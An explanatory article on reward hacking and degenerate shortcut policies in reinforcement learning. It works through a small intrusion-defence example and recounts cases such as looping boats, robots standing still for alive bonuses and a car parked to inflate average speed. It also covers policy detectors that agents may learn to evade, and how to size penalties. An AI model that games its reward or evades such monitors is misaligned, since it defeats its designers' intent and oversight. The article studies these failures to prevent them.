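# Preventing degenerate shortcut policies in reinforcement-learning environments with penalties, action costs and adversaries

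## What is a degenerate policy, and why does training find it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Everything the agent deals with is its environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot and its floor, or a model of a computer network. The environment's state is everything about it that affects what happens next. The agent often sees only part of the state, called its observation. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes.

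An episode is a run from a starting state to a stopping point, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers often make later rewards count less by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36 per cent of its full value. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, and the agent has no other information about what its designers meant.

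The true objective is what the designers want the agent to achieve. The environment gives the agent a proxy reward, a number the designers hope will rise and fall with the true objective. Reward hacking means raising the proxy while failing or harming the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) first formally defined it in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, where two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot should clean three rooms, each worth 1, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. They proved that if the agent may randomise freely among its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives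 every policy the same value.

A degenerate policy is a simple routine that scores well while ignoring most of what the task requires. Often it is a constant-action policy, which takes the same action, or no action, at every step regardless of what the agent observes. It may also be a longer open-loop policy, a fixed sequence of actions that does not depend on observations, such as pressing a button every third step.

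### One machine under attack

In a small numerical example of these terms, the agent is a defender protecting one machine from one attacker. If the machine is clean at the start of a step, the attacker compromises it with probability 0.1, and it stays compromised until the defender restores it. An alarm sounds with probability 0.5 on each step that the machine is compromised, and never sounds when it is clean. The defender sees only the alarm, then either waits or restores the machine. The defender receives a reward of −2 for each step that ends with the machine compromised and −c for each restore.

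Security researchers work with larger versions of this problem. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) treats each server in a replicated service as a machine that a controller can either leave alone or recover at a cost, based on intrusion alerts. The repair problem in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) has a sensor that can also raise false alarms, which don't occur in the single-machine example. The single machine's costs are also in the usual range. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives as an illustration −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for not intervening.

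A defender that restores at every step never ends a step compromised, so its long-run cost per step is the cost of restoring, c. A defender that never restores loses the machine after ten steps on average and incurs a cost of 2 per step from then on.

The defender who restores on the alarm repeats a cycle. From a clean start, the attacker takes ten steps on average to get in, including the step of the break-in. The alarm has an even chance of sounding on that step and on each step after it, so it stays silent for one step on average before it sounds. The average cycle therefore lasts eleven steps and contains one step that ends compromised and one restore. The cost per step is (2 + c)/11, or 0.0909 × (2 + c).

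| Policy | Long-run cost per step | At c = 0 | At c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always restore | c | 0 | 1 |
| Never restore | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Restore on alarm | 0.0909 × (2 + c) | 0.18 | 0.27 |

At c = 0, restoring carries no penalty, and no policy can do better than always restoring. The best action is then the same whether or not the alarm sounds, so the agent gains nothing by learning what the alarm means. A defender that tosses a coin at every step and restores on heads catches a compromised machine with probability one half, the same as the alarm, so it also ends one step in eleven compromised. At c = 0 it earns the same return as a defender that follows the alarm, even though it restores on half of all steps and the other restores on one in eleven.

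Kreidl (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, analyses a similar problem in which the defender detects attacks perfectly. Always resetting costs c_R per stage, while resetting only upon an attack costs p_A × c_R/(1 + p_A), where p_A is the chance that an attack begins. The second cost is smaller for any positive c_R, so Kreidl rules out policies that reset a healthy system. This reasoning is sound because the model's assumptions ensure that c_R is positive; at c_R = 0 the two costs would be equal. The best policy in the one-machine example likewise depends on c, which has to be large enough to affect the choice but not so large that restoring is never worthwhile.

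### When the simple policy is the right one

Always restoring at c = 0 is optimal under the reward as written. It is a degenerate shortcut if restoring does harm that the designer left out of the reward, such as disconnecting users from the service. If restoring has no downside for the machine's owner, constant restoring is the correct policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy brings the true reward below what the base policy earns. Suppose the base policy is to restore on the alarm, and a restore has a true cost of 5 in lost service while the proxy sets c = 0. Under the base policy, the correlation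 between proxy and true reward is about 0.29, which is weak but positive, so the proxy counts as reasonable. The agent trained on it restores constantly, at a true cost of 5 per step against 0.64 for the base policy, which makes this reward hacking. Under this definition, a policy isn't reward hacking merely because it is mediocre, but the designer still has to choose the base policy.

Simplicity by itself is poor evidence of a shortcut. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made simulated robots walk by moving each joint along a wave fixed in advance, with no sensor input at all. Over five standard tasks these open-loop policies did about as well as PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and less well than SAC, a stronger one. On a real four-legged robot the order changed. The SAC policy had reached 0.81 metres per second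 in simulation and managed 0.04 on the hardware, while the open-loop gait went from 0.55 to 0.36. The true objective was forward speed, and the robot did walk forward. (Pushes from outside did hurt the open-loop gaits, as one would expect of a robot that cannot feel them.)

There are also problems where a timer is provably best. *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs* (Avrachenkov, Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2026) studies a controller that sees the state of a system only when it restarts that system. If the expected running cost never falls while the controller leaves the system alone, an optimal policy is to restart after a set time that depends only on the state last seen. Disconnecting the alarm turns the one-machine example into a problem of this kind. At c = 1, the best timer then restores every third step and costs 0.53 per step. When the alarm is connected, the same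 timer ignores information the defender could use, and it costs almost twice as much as restoring on the alarm.

So far the simple policy has been the best one under some reward, written or intended. Training can also stop at a policy that is not the best under the written reward, and the two failures look alike in the agent's behavior. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, separates them in a teaching exercise on a five-by-five grid. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, each step gives −0.1, and falling into a pit normally gives −10 and ends the episode. When students change the pit's reward to +5, the agent dives into pits because it has explored too little. The reward still favors the goal. At γ = 0.95, walking there is worth 6.38 from the start, and the nearest pit is worth only about 4.0. At +20 the pit is worth nearly 17, and diving in is the optimal policy. To tell the two cases apart,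 Jueng computes the optimal policy and compares it with the learned one, which is easy on 25 squares but infeasible in most environments of practical interest.

### Why training arrives there

When a shortcut is the best policy under the written reward, a competent learner should end up with it. It is harder to explain why a learner settles on always restoring at c = 1, when reading the alarm would cut its costs by almost three quarters.

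Training finds a constant action partly because the agent only has to make that action more likely, whatever it observes. To learn to restore when the alarm sounds, the agent must make restoring more likely after an alarm and less likely after silence. It also has few alarms to learn from, because a defender acting at random hears one on only one step in eleven.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) observed an agent learning crude rules of this sort first. The agent had to reach a goal in a grid. The goal was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. In the first phase of training, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. This rule ignores the goal's location but still earns reward whenever the goal is in the corner. In the second phase, the agent headed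 firmly for the top-left region, passing through the goal where it could. It went straight to the goal only in the third phase.

Their explanation comes from an idealised Bayesian learner. After n samples of experience, the learner scores each family of policies at roughly n × regret + λ log n and favours the lowest score. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible return, and λ measures the complexity of the policy. When n is small, the complexity term can outweigh the regret term, so a simple policy with high regret scores best. As n grows, the regret term dominates. This account predicts the right order of events, but it is more suggestive than established, because ordinary training is not Bayesian inference and the experimental support comes from a gridworld.

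Random exploration also favors behavior that brings reward early. An agent acting at random will find a one-action routine within its first episodes, but may need thousands to find a skilled sequence. The problem is worse when the agent receives no reward at all. *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that receives only zeros at the start of training. Its value estimates are almost flat, the gradient that should improve the policy is close to zero, and the updates stall in a closed loop.

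Differences in variance can also lead training to a degenerate policy. At c = 1, always restoring loses exactly 1 at every step, while restoring on the alarm loses 0, 1 or 2 depending on chance. Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this difference traps Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a value estimate for each action and mostly takes the action with the highest. They call the trap "boring areas" and give examples such as standing in place and driving in circles. A run of bad luck pushes the estimate for the better but noisier action below that of the steadier one. The agent then switches and collects data only about the steadier action, whose consistent rewards give it no reason to switch back.

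Vivanti (2021), in *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?*, reports an extreme case with two levers. One always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives 1 on average with a standard deviation of 2.5. All 100 simulated learners ended on the lever that gives nothing. The mechanism is clearest for a learner that keeps a plain running average and gives each new reward a weight of 0.05. Its estimate for the good lever varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.4, so it eventually drops below zero, and the learner then switches to the other lever for good. The discounted update rule printed in the paper should let a learner return, because the zero-reward lever's estimate shrinks as the agent keeps pulling it. It is therefore safest to read the permanent trap as a result about plain averages. Vivanti and colleagues note that a very small learning rate makes the trap rare but slows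 training.

The underlying bias also arises without Q-learning. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) analyses a learner that tries an option twice, then ten more times if the first results were good but only once more if they were bad. If the option's true average is 0, the learner's expected final average is −0.141 when the standard deviation is 1 and −0.705 when it is 5. Further trials dilute good luck more than bad luck, so the noisier an option is, the more this kind of learner underrates it.

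Policy-gradient methods, which shift the policy directly towards actions that have produced high rewards, can get stuck on one action. They usually compare each reward with a reference value called the baseline. If the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this committal behaviour and shows that it can quickly drive policies to a single action, sometimes the wrong one, even when the updates are only as noisy as they would be under a higher baseline. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that, in a variant that scales every update to a standard length, the agent has a probability above zero of repeating a rewarding action forever, even if that action is not the best one. As long as the agent keeps sampling the action, each update raises its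 score by at least a fixed amount and raises no other score, so the chance of trying anything else shrinks fast enough that the agent may never do so.

How hard a shortcut is to leave depends on the task. Some shortcuts are true local optima, where every small change to the policy lowers the return, and *Umbrella Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists getting stuck at such points as a general difficulty in reinforcement learning. The shortcut in the one-machine example is easier to escape. At c = 1, if a defender who always restores happens to wait through a silent step, the machine has a 1-in-19 chance of being compromised, so the defender loses about 0.11 on average instead of 1. An agent that still explores will soon find this improvement. But training schedules commonly reduce exploration over time, and an agent that settles on constant restoring before it has tried waiting often enough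 may never find it.

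## What have these shortcuts looked like in simulated control tasks?

Researchers have recorded these shortcuts since at least the 1990s, mostly in video games and simulated robots. The agents moved in circles, stood still, ended the episode early or exploited a fault in the simulator. Usually a single term in the reward function rewarded the shortcut, and the designers fixed the problem by changing that term.

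### Going round in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent therefore rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, gaining reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

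*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the problem with a short chain of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To encourage the agent to reach the goal faster, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step toward it. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back gives a net reward of 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more reward than it would by going straight to the goal.

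The best-known loop comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game's score, which depends on hitting targets along the route and not on progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players. The agent had to time its turns to arrive just as the targets reappeared, so a check for constant actions would have missed the loop.

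OpenAI did not report a corrected reward for the game. It proposed training the agent to imitate human players, asking people to rate its episodes, or letting it learn from many other racing games that finishing matters. It added that what the agent learns from other games could be wrong.

Agents often repeat a short loop of actions for reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites agents in three Atari games that circled to collect a small reward repeatedly. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts how a soccer robot was rewarded for touching the ball, so it stood next to the ball and vibrated.

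Designers can also block a loop in advance. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), the agent had to come within 100 metres of a goal and began to receive partial rewards at 200 metres. The designers gave each partial reward only once per location, and only if the agent was getting closer. This stopped the agent from repeatedly collecting rewards around the goal, although it could still earn slightly more by taking a longer route.

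### Paying for progress without paying for circles

There is a general way to reward progress without creating a loop. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain, start from a potential Φ. This is a number the designer assigns to every state, usually higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

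F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves to one with lower potential. The table compares this rule with a naive bonus that rewards progress but does not penalize retreat, using a loop of three states, A, B and C, with potentials 0, 3 and 6, and γ = 0.95.

| Step | Weight after discounting | Naive bonus | F | F after discounting |
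|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 3 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| B to C | 0.95 | 3 | 2.70 | 2.565 |
| C to A | 0.9025 | 0 | −6.00 | −5.415 |
| Whole circuit, discounted | | 5.85 | | 0 |

Circling forever is worth about 41 under the naive bonus, but nothing under the potential if A's potential is zero. The potentials of B and C each enter the sum twice with opposite signs, so they cancel. If A's potential is not zero, a circuit is worth (γ³ − 1)Φ(A). The agent would receive the same amount by standing still at A for three steps, so it still gains nothing by circling.

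The same cancellation leaves the best policy unchanged. Klassen shows that the extra reward lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change. The result holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other form of extra reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. In tasks that end, the potential must be zero in the final states.

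This guarantee covers only the extra reward. If a shortcut is already optimal under the original reward, it stays optimal after a potential is added. The CoastRunners boat would still circle, because its targets were part of the original score. In the one-machine example at c = 0, always restoring stays optimal whatever potential the designer adds.

The guarantee also does not cover what happens during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents with the PPO algorithm on two small grids. One was divided by a wall and the other by a line of lava, each with a single gap, and stepping into the lava ended the episode. With a naive bonus for reducing the straight-line distance to the goal, none of 20 agents learned either task, and almost all their test episodes were loops. With the same distance in potential form, the agents ended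 up succeeding in 97 per cent of tests on the wall grid and 61 per cent on the lava grid.

But the potential also drew agents into the lava early on. In the first 500,000 training steps, 53 per cent of episodes ended there, against 23 per cent with no extra reward. The potential was negative everywhere except in final states, including lava, where it had to be zero. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore gave an immediate reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward gave about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards add up to the same discounted total whether or not the agent dies, so dying is never the best policy, but agents early in training still respond to the immediate reward.

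When Khabibullaev and Dandekar based the potential on distance along the shortest open path, deaths fell to 29 per cent and final success on the lava grid rose to 93 per cent, against 76 per cent with no extra reward. But with a narrower field of view on the wall grid, three of ten agents looped until time ran out and never learned, while all ten without the extra reward succeeded. The researchers suspected that a small reward for standing still caused this. They shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty, but two of ten agents still failed, so the cause is still unknown.

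Potentials aren't standard practice in robotics either. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot controllers use simpler bonuses with no such guarantee. In the paper's test on a simulated running humanoid, potentials barely sped up learning but made the result less sensitive to the size of each reward term.

### Staying alive without working

Environments for simulated walking robots often include an alive bonus, a fixed reward for each step on which the robot has not fallen. In Humanoid, a standard test in which a human-like figure should move forward, the bonus is 5 per step. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, point out that a figure standing still for the full 1,000 steps collects 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of balancing. If it topples forward at the end, it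 gets more than 5,000. Other researchers had used scores of 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds for success, and a figure standing still easily exceeds the first.

One search method, which makes random changes to a policy and keeps those that raise the return, repeatedly produced robots that collected a bonus for staying upright by standing still for a thousand steps. Its developers subtracted the bonus during training, restored it for scoring, and set the score threshold at 6,000. *ClipUp* (2020) reports the same problem with a related search method. After the same fix, its agents also passed 6,000 on Humanoid.

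Removing the bonus does not always help. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, using ten training runs for each, and excluded the bonus when scoring the policies. The walkers trained with a bonus of 1 did best by a wide margin. Those trained with no bonus fell forward, and those trained with a bonus of 5 balanced but never took a step. These results probably differ from those of Mania and colleagues because the learning algorithms differ. Mania and colleagues used random search, which tried policies that add no noise to their actions, whereas Reda and colleagues used TD3, which explores by adding noise to each action. Mania and colleagues suspected that designers had included the bonus to help agents whose random movements keep knocking them over.

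A constant-action policy, which repeats exactly the same action at every step, can keep a walker standing still. Reda and colleagues let some policies choose target angles for the joints, with a low-level controller supplying the force. One fixed set of angles then holds the walker upright, and the walker collects the alive bonus at every step. The researchers kept the reward unchanged but trained the walker from a wider range of starting postures until it had a basic gait, then moved it to the usual start.

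In a competition to control a simulated human with a prosthetic leg, one team met the same behaviour without any alive bonus. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics*, the collected account of the solutions, explains that the original penalty for not moving was very low, so agents settled for standing. As *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes, the team multiplied the penalty by 8 and capped it at 12, which made the reward for standing slightly negative, while moving at the right speed still earned 10. The team also shaped the gait with penalties alone, because in trials with positive rewards the agent had pursued the added rewards for their own sake. (An agent that idles because acting costs too much looks similar, but the charge on its actions is what keeps it still.)

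Alive bonuses can also fail when designers copy them to a different body. *PhySA* (2026) reused the Humanoid bonus on the Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid robot. The bonus required a height of at least 1.1 metres, but the G1 is only 0.793 metres tall, so the agent received −10 at every step. Lowering the threshold to 0.61 metres let the agent earn the bonus 94 per cent of the time. The method still didn't produce the smoother walking on the G1 that it had on Humanoid, so the threshold was only part of the problem.

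### Ending the episode early

A penalty that the agent can't avoid gives it a reason to end the episode. If every step carries a penalty of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.95, wandering forever gives a total discounted penalty of 20. An agent that has not found the goal then does better by taking any exit with a penalty below 20. In Jueng's five-by-five grid, the step penalty is only 0.1, so wandering forever totals 2, and entering a pit with a penalty of 10 is worse than wandering.

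Researchers have studied these shortcuts most closely in adversarial imitation learning, where a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's. The agent receives more reward when its behaviour looks more like the expert's. Because the discriminator's output D lies between 0 and 1, a reward of log D is never positive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) warns that an agent may then end the episode as quickly as possible instead of completing the task. Other reward formulas are never negative, and Kostrikov and colleagues (2018) found in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that an agent trained with them can keep collecting reward without attempting what the expert demonstrated.

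Part of the problem is software that gives every final state a value of zero. This makes ending the episode attractive to the agent when all other rewards are negative and unattractive when they are all positive. Kostrikov and colleagues had the agent also learn a reward for the state after the ending. The 2020 paper argues that this may not be enough when a task can end in several ways and only some count as success.

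A learner biased towards short or long episodes can do well by luck if the task happens to favour that length. *DERAIL* (2020) therefore includes a test with three states, in which the agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out or enter the third and end the episode. Every step earns 1 in one version of the test and −1 in the other. A learner biased towards ending early does well when steps earn −1 and badly when they earn 1, and the opposite bias produces the opposite results.

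### Exploiting the simulator

DeepMind keeps a public list of specification gaming, its term for behaviour that meets an objective as literally stated without achieving the intended result. Some entries predate modern reinforcement learning. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that were supposed to walk or crawl to a target, but he got tall, rigid ones that reached it by falling over. He then made taller creatures start farther from the target. In 2013 Tom Murphy's game-playing program paused Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose.

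Other agents exploit errors in the simulator. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in the Atari game Riverraid for keeping their plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents triggered a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, so they earned the reward without flying.

Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* discusses another entry on the list, a simulated cheetah whose controller exploited its physics simulator. The post argues that differences between simulation and reality prevent some of the most exploitative behaviour on physical robots. An agent that will operate in software lacks that protection, because faults in the program are part of its real environment.

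### Do more capable agents find more shortcuts?

Most of the cases so far are isolated discoveries. Pan and colleagues did the first systematic study, using four environments that each have a true reward and one or more proxies. In the traffic simulator, the agent controls a few cars among human-like drivers, either where a side road merges onto a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the COVID simulator, the agent raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing each day, and sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose simulator, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is Riverraid.

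Of the nine proxy rewards, some gave the right terms the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right thing in too small an area.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as agents grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Charge for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Charge for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
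| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Charge for illness too small | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Charge for jerky movement too small | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost to the patient | Yes | No |

In their main test, Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agent's neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but under five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. Under four of those five, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain size. The researchers call such a drop a phase transition because the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour.

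The clearest switch happened at the highway merge, where the proxy rewarded average speed although the designers wanted short commutes. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger, more capable networks found a constant-action policy of keeping the car stopped on the side road. Cars on the highway far outnumbered those waiting, so average speed rose, but the people in the stopped car never reached their destinations and the average commute became much longer. In the COVID simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both illness and average restrictions low, but did political damage that the proxy didn't measure.

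The glucose case is more debatable. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin, and at American prices the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. That is a failure if the patient wants the cheapest treatment, but a patient who can afford the insulin might prefer the larger network's policy.

Size is an imperfect measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues varied three other things:

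- **Action resolution.** In traffic, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. With finer steps the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
- **Training time.** In Riverraid, with too small a charge for jerky movement, proxy and true reward rose together at first. With further training the proxy kept rising and the true reward fell, even though larger networks had caused no harm under this proxy.
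- **Quality of observation.** In the COVID simulator, more testing gave the agent better information. Its proxy reward hardly changed and its true reward fell slightly.

Greater capability did no harm when the same skills raised both the proxy and the true reward. In Riverraid with the shooting penalty, larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points in the actual game. In the table, true reward fell under four of the five proxies with the wrong measure or scope, but under only one of the four with wrong weights. This suggests that a missing or substituted term is more dangerous than a badly weighted one, though nine hand-made proxies are too few to establish a rule.

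Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward would not have caught these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 episodes, once early in training and once at the highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually lower for the trained agent but still clearly positive, and only average speed at the merge correlated negatively with its true reward. This fits Skalse and colleagues' theorem, which requires an identical ranking of policies, a far stronger condition than positive correlation.

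Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward. Each detector compared a trusted policy, usually a small network with acceptable results, with the policy being tested. At regular points in an episode, it measured the Jensen–Shannon or Hellinger distance between the probabilities the two policies gave to each action, then took either the average or the range of those distances over the episode. The table gives the chance that a detector scored a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one; guessing would give 50 per cent.

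| Proxy | Bad policies / all policies | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 / 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured in too small an area | 9 / 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed in place of commute time | 7 / 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 / 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
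| COVID, political cost left out | 6 / 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task, and both averages were little better than chance on the proxy that produced the stopped car. The tests were also easier than real use would be, because the single researcher who labelled the policies left out the ambiguous ones. The set held only 74 policies. Pan and colleagues add that an agent trained against a detector may learn to evade it.

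Later research made the comparison during training. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan penalised agents for drifting from a base policy, and found that comparing the situations the two policies reach works better than comparing only their actions. Researchers have also found reward hacking in language-model agents, where the shortcuts are harder to recognise than a boat going in circles.

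## How large must a penalty be, and when is it too large?

Designers fixed many of these shortcuts by changing a number until the agent behaved better. In an environment small enough to analyse, a designer can instead calculate the break-even penalty, at which two policies earn the same return. Raising the penalty past that point changes which policy earns more.

### Two limits for one machine

In the one-machine example, a defender who follows the alarm restores the machine once every eleven steps on average, and one of those steps ends with the machine compromised. A defender who always restores does so eleven times over the same period. Following the alarm therefore saves ten restores but adds one compromised step, which carries a penalty of 2, so it is the better policy when 10c > 2, or c > 0.2.

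A defender who never restores is compromised at the end of all eleven steps. Following the alarm avoids ten of those compromised steps, worth 20 in total, and requires one restore, so it is the better policy as long as c is below 20.

The same comparison works for other attackers and alarms. Let a be the chance of a break-in on each step, q the chance that the alarm sounds on a compromised step, and L the penalty for a step that ends compromised. The alarm misses m = 1/q − 1 compromised steps on average, so a cycle lasts 1/a + m steps. Over one cycle, following the alarm costs Lm + c, always restoring costs c(1/a + m), and never restoring costs L(1/a + m). Following the alarm beats both when

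Lm / (1/a + m − 1) < c < L/a.

| Chance of attack, a | Chance of alarm, q | c must exceed | c must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.80 | 4 |

A better alarm lowers the first limit, and with a perfect alarm any positive c is enough, as in Kreidl's model. The alarm has no effect on the upper limit, because each step it misses is a compromised step for both defenders. More frequent attacks narrow the range from both ends. A restore cost of 5 is reasonable when the attacker succeeds on one step in ten, but when the attacker succeeds on every second step, the defender does better by giving up.

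Which policy does best depends only on the ratio of c to L. If the designer fixes c at 1 and varies L, the penalty for a compromised step, following the alarm beats both constant policies when L is between 0.1 and 10. When L is above 10, always restoring beats following the alarm, so raising the penalty too far can make a constant policy the better choice again.

A break-even penalty compares only two policies, and a third may beat both. At c = 0.2, always restoring and following the alarm each cost 0.2 per step, but following the alarm and also restoring rather than waiting through a second silent step in a row costs only about 0.154. Always restoring is optimal only up to c = 2/19 (about 0.105), because above that the saving from skipping a restore on a silent step exceeds the expected loss. Between 2/19 and 4/9 (about 0.44), the best defender restores on the alarm and also after a set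 number of silent steps. Relying on the alarm alone is optimal from c = 4/9 up to 20, a range that safely includes c = 1.

### When a disaster is permanent

The defender can always restore the machine, but in many environments a mistake leads to a permanent failure, sometimes after a delay. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out a penalty large enough to deter such mistakes. The designer marks certain states as unsafe, such as a robot lying on the ground. A state is irrecoverable if it isn't unsafe yet but every sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state. Their example is a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time.

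The bound assumes that the environment is deterministic, that every reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that an agent in an irrecoverable state reaches an unsafe one within H steps. After reaching the unsafe state, the agent receives −C at every step forever. The proof compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one.

After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect r_max for H steps and then −C at every later step. The discounted total is at most

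[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever, and the worst it can then receive is r_min at every step, which totals r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certainly better if the first total is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives

r_max − γ^H(r_max + C) < r_min,

and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards from 0 to 1 and H = 10, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 at γ = 0.99 and 1.87 at γ = 0.9. The lower discount factor requires a larger penalty because it reduces the weight of a disaster ten steps away.

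These amounts look small because the agent incurs them at every step forever. Many environments instead apply a penalty once and end the episode. The single penalty equivalent to a per-step penalty C is C/(1 − γ), or about 10.6 at γ = 0.99 and 18.7 at γ = 0.9. A designer who used the per-step value of 0.11 as a single penalty at γ = 0.99 would make it about 100 times too small.

The bound also depends on where the rewards lie relative to zero. If they run from −1 to 0, the single penalty must exceed about 111 at γ = 0.99, because a disaster also stops the negative rewards. This incentive may explain a failure in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), although the paper doesn't establish the cause. In its task, a robot arm reaches for a goal among pillars. The arm is penalized at every step for its distance from the goal, plus a constant step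 cost, and the default penalty for a collision is only 0.2. In early runs where a collision ended the episode, one policy came to collide every time. The researchers then let the arm pass through the pillars and penalized it for each step inside one.

When safe steps earn positive rewards, ending the episode on failure adds to the penalty because the agent loses future rewards. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) notes this for agents that earn a bonus for acting unpredictably. They lose the bonus when failure ends the episode, so a smaller explicit penalty is enough.

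Thomas and colleagues' bound is sufficient but often larger than necessary, since few environments combine the worst safe outcome with the best unsafe one. It also doesn't extend easily to environments where outcomes depend on chance. They outline an extension in which an action counts as dangerous if even the best later play leaves a probability of disaster of at least p. They assume that a dangerous action leads to disaster within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula needs qγ^H to be larger than p, but they note that q can't exceed p. When r_max is positive, no penalty can meet both conditions, because an action they count as safe may still end in disaster with probability just under p, so raising the penalty makes the safe action look worse too.

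### A bound that allows for chance

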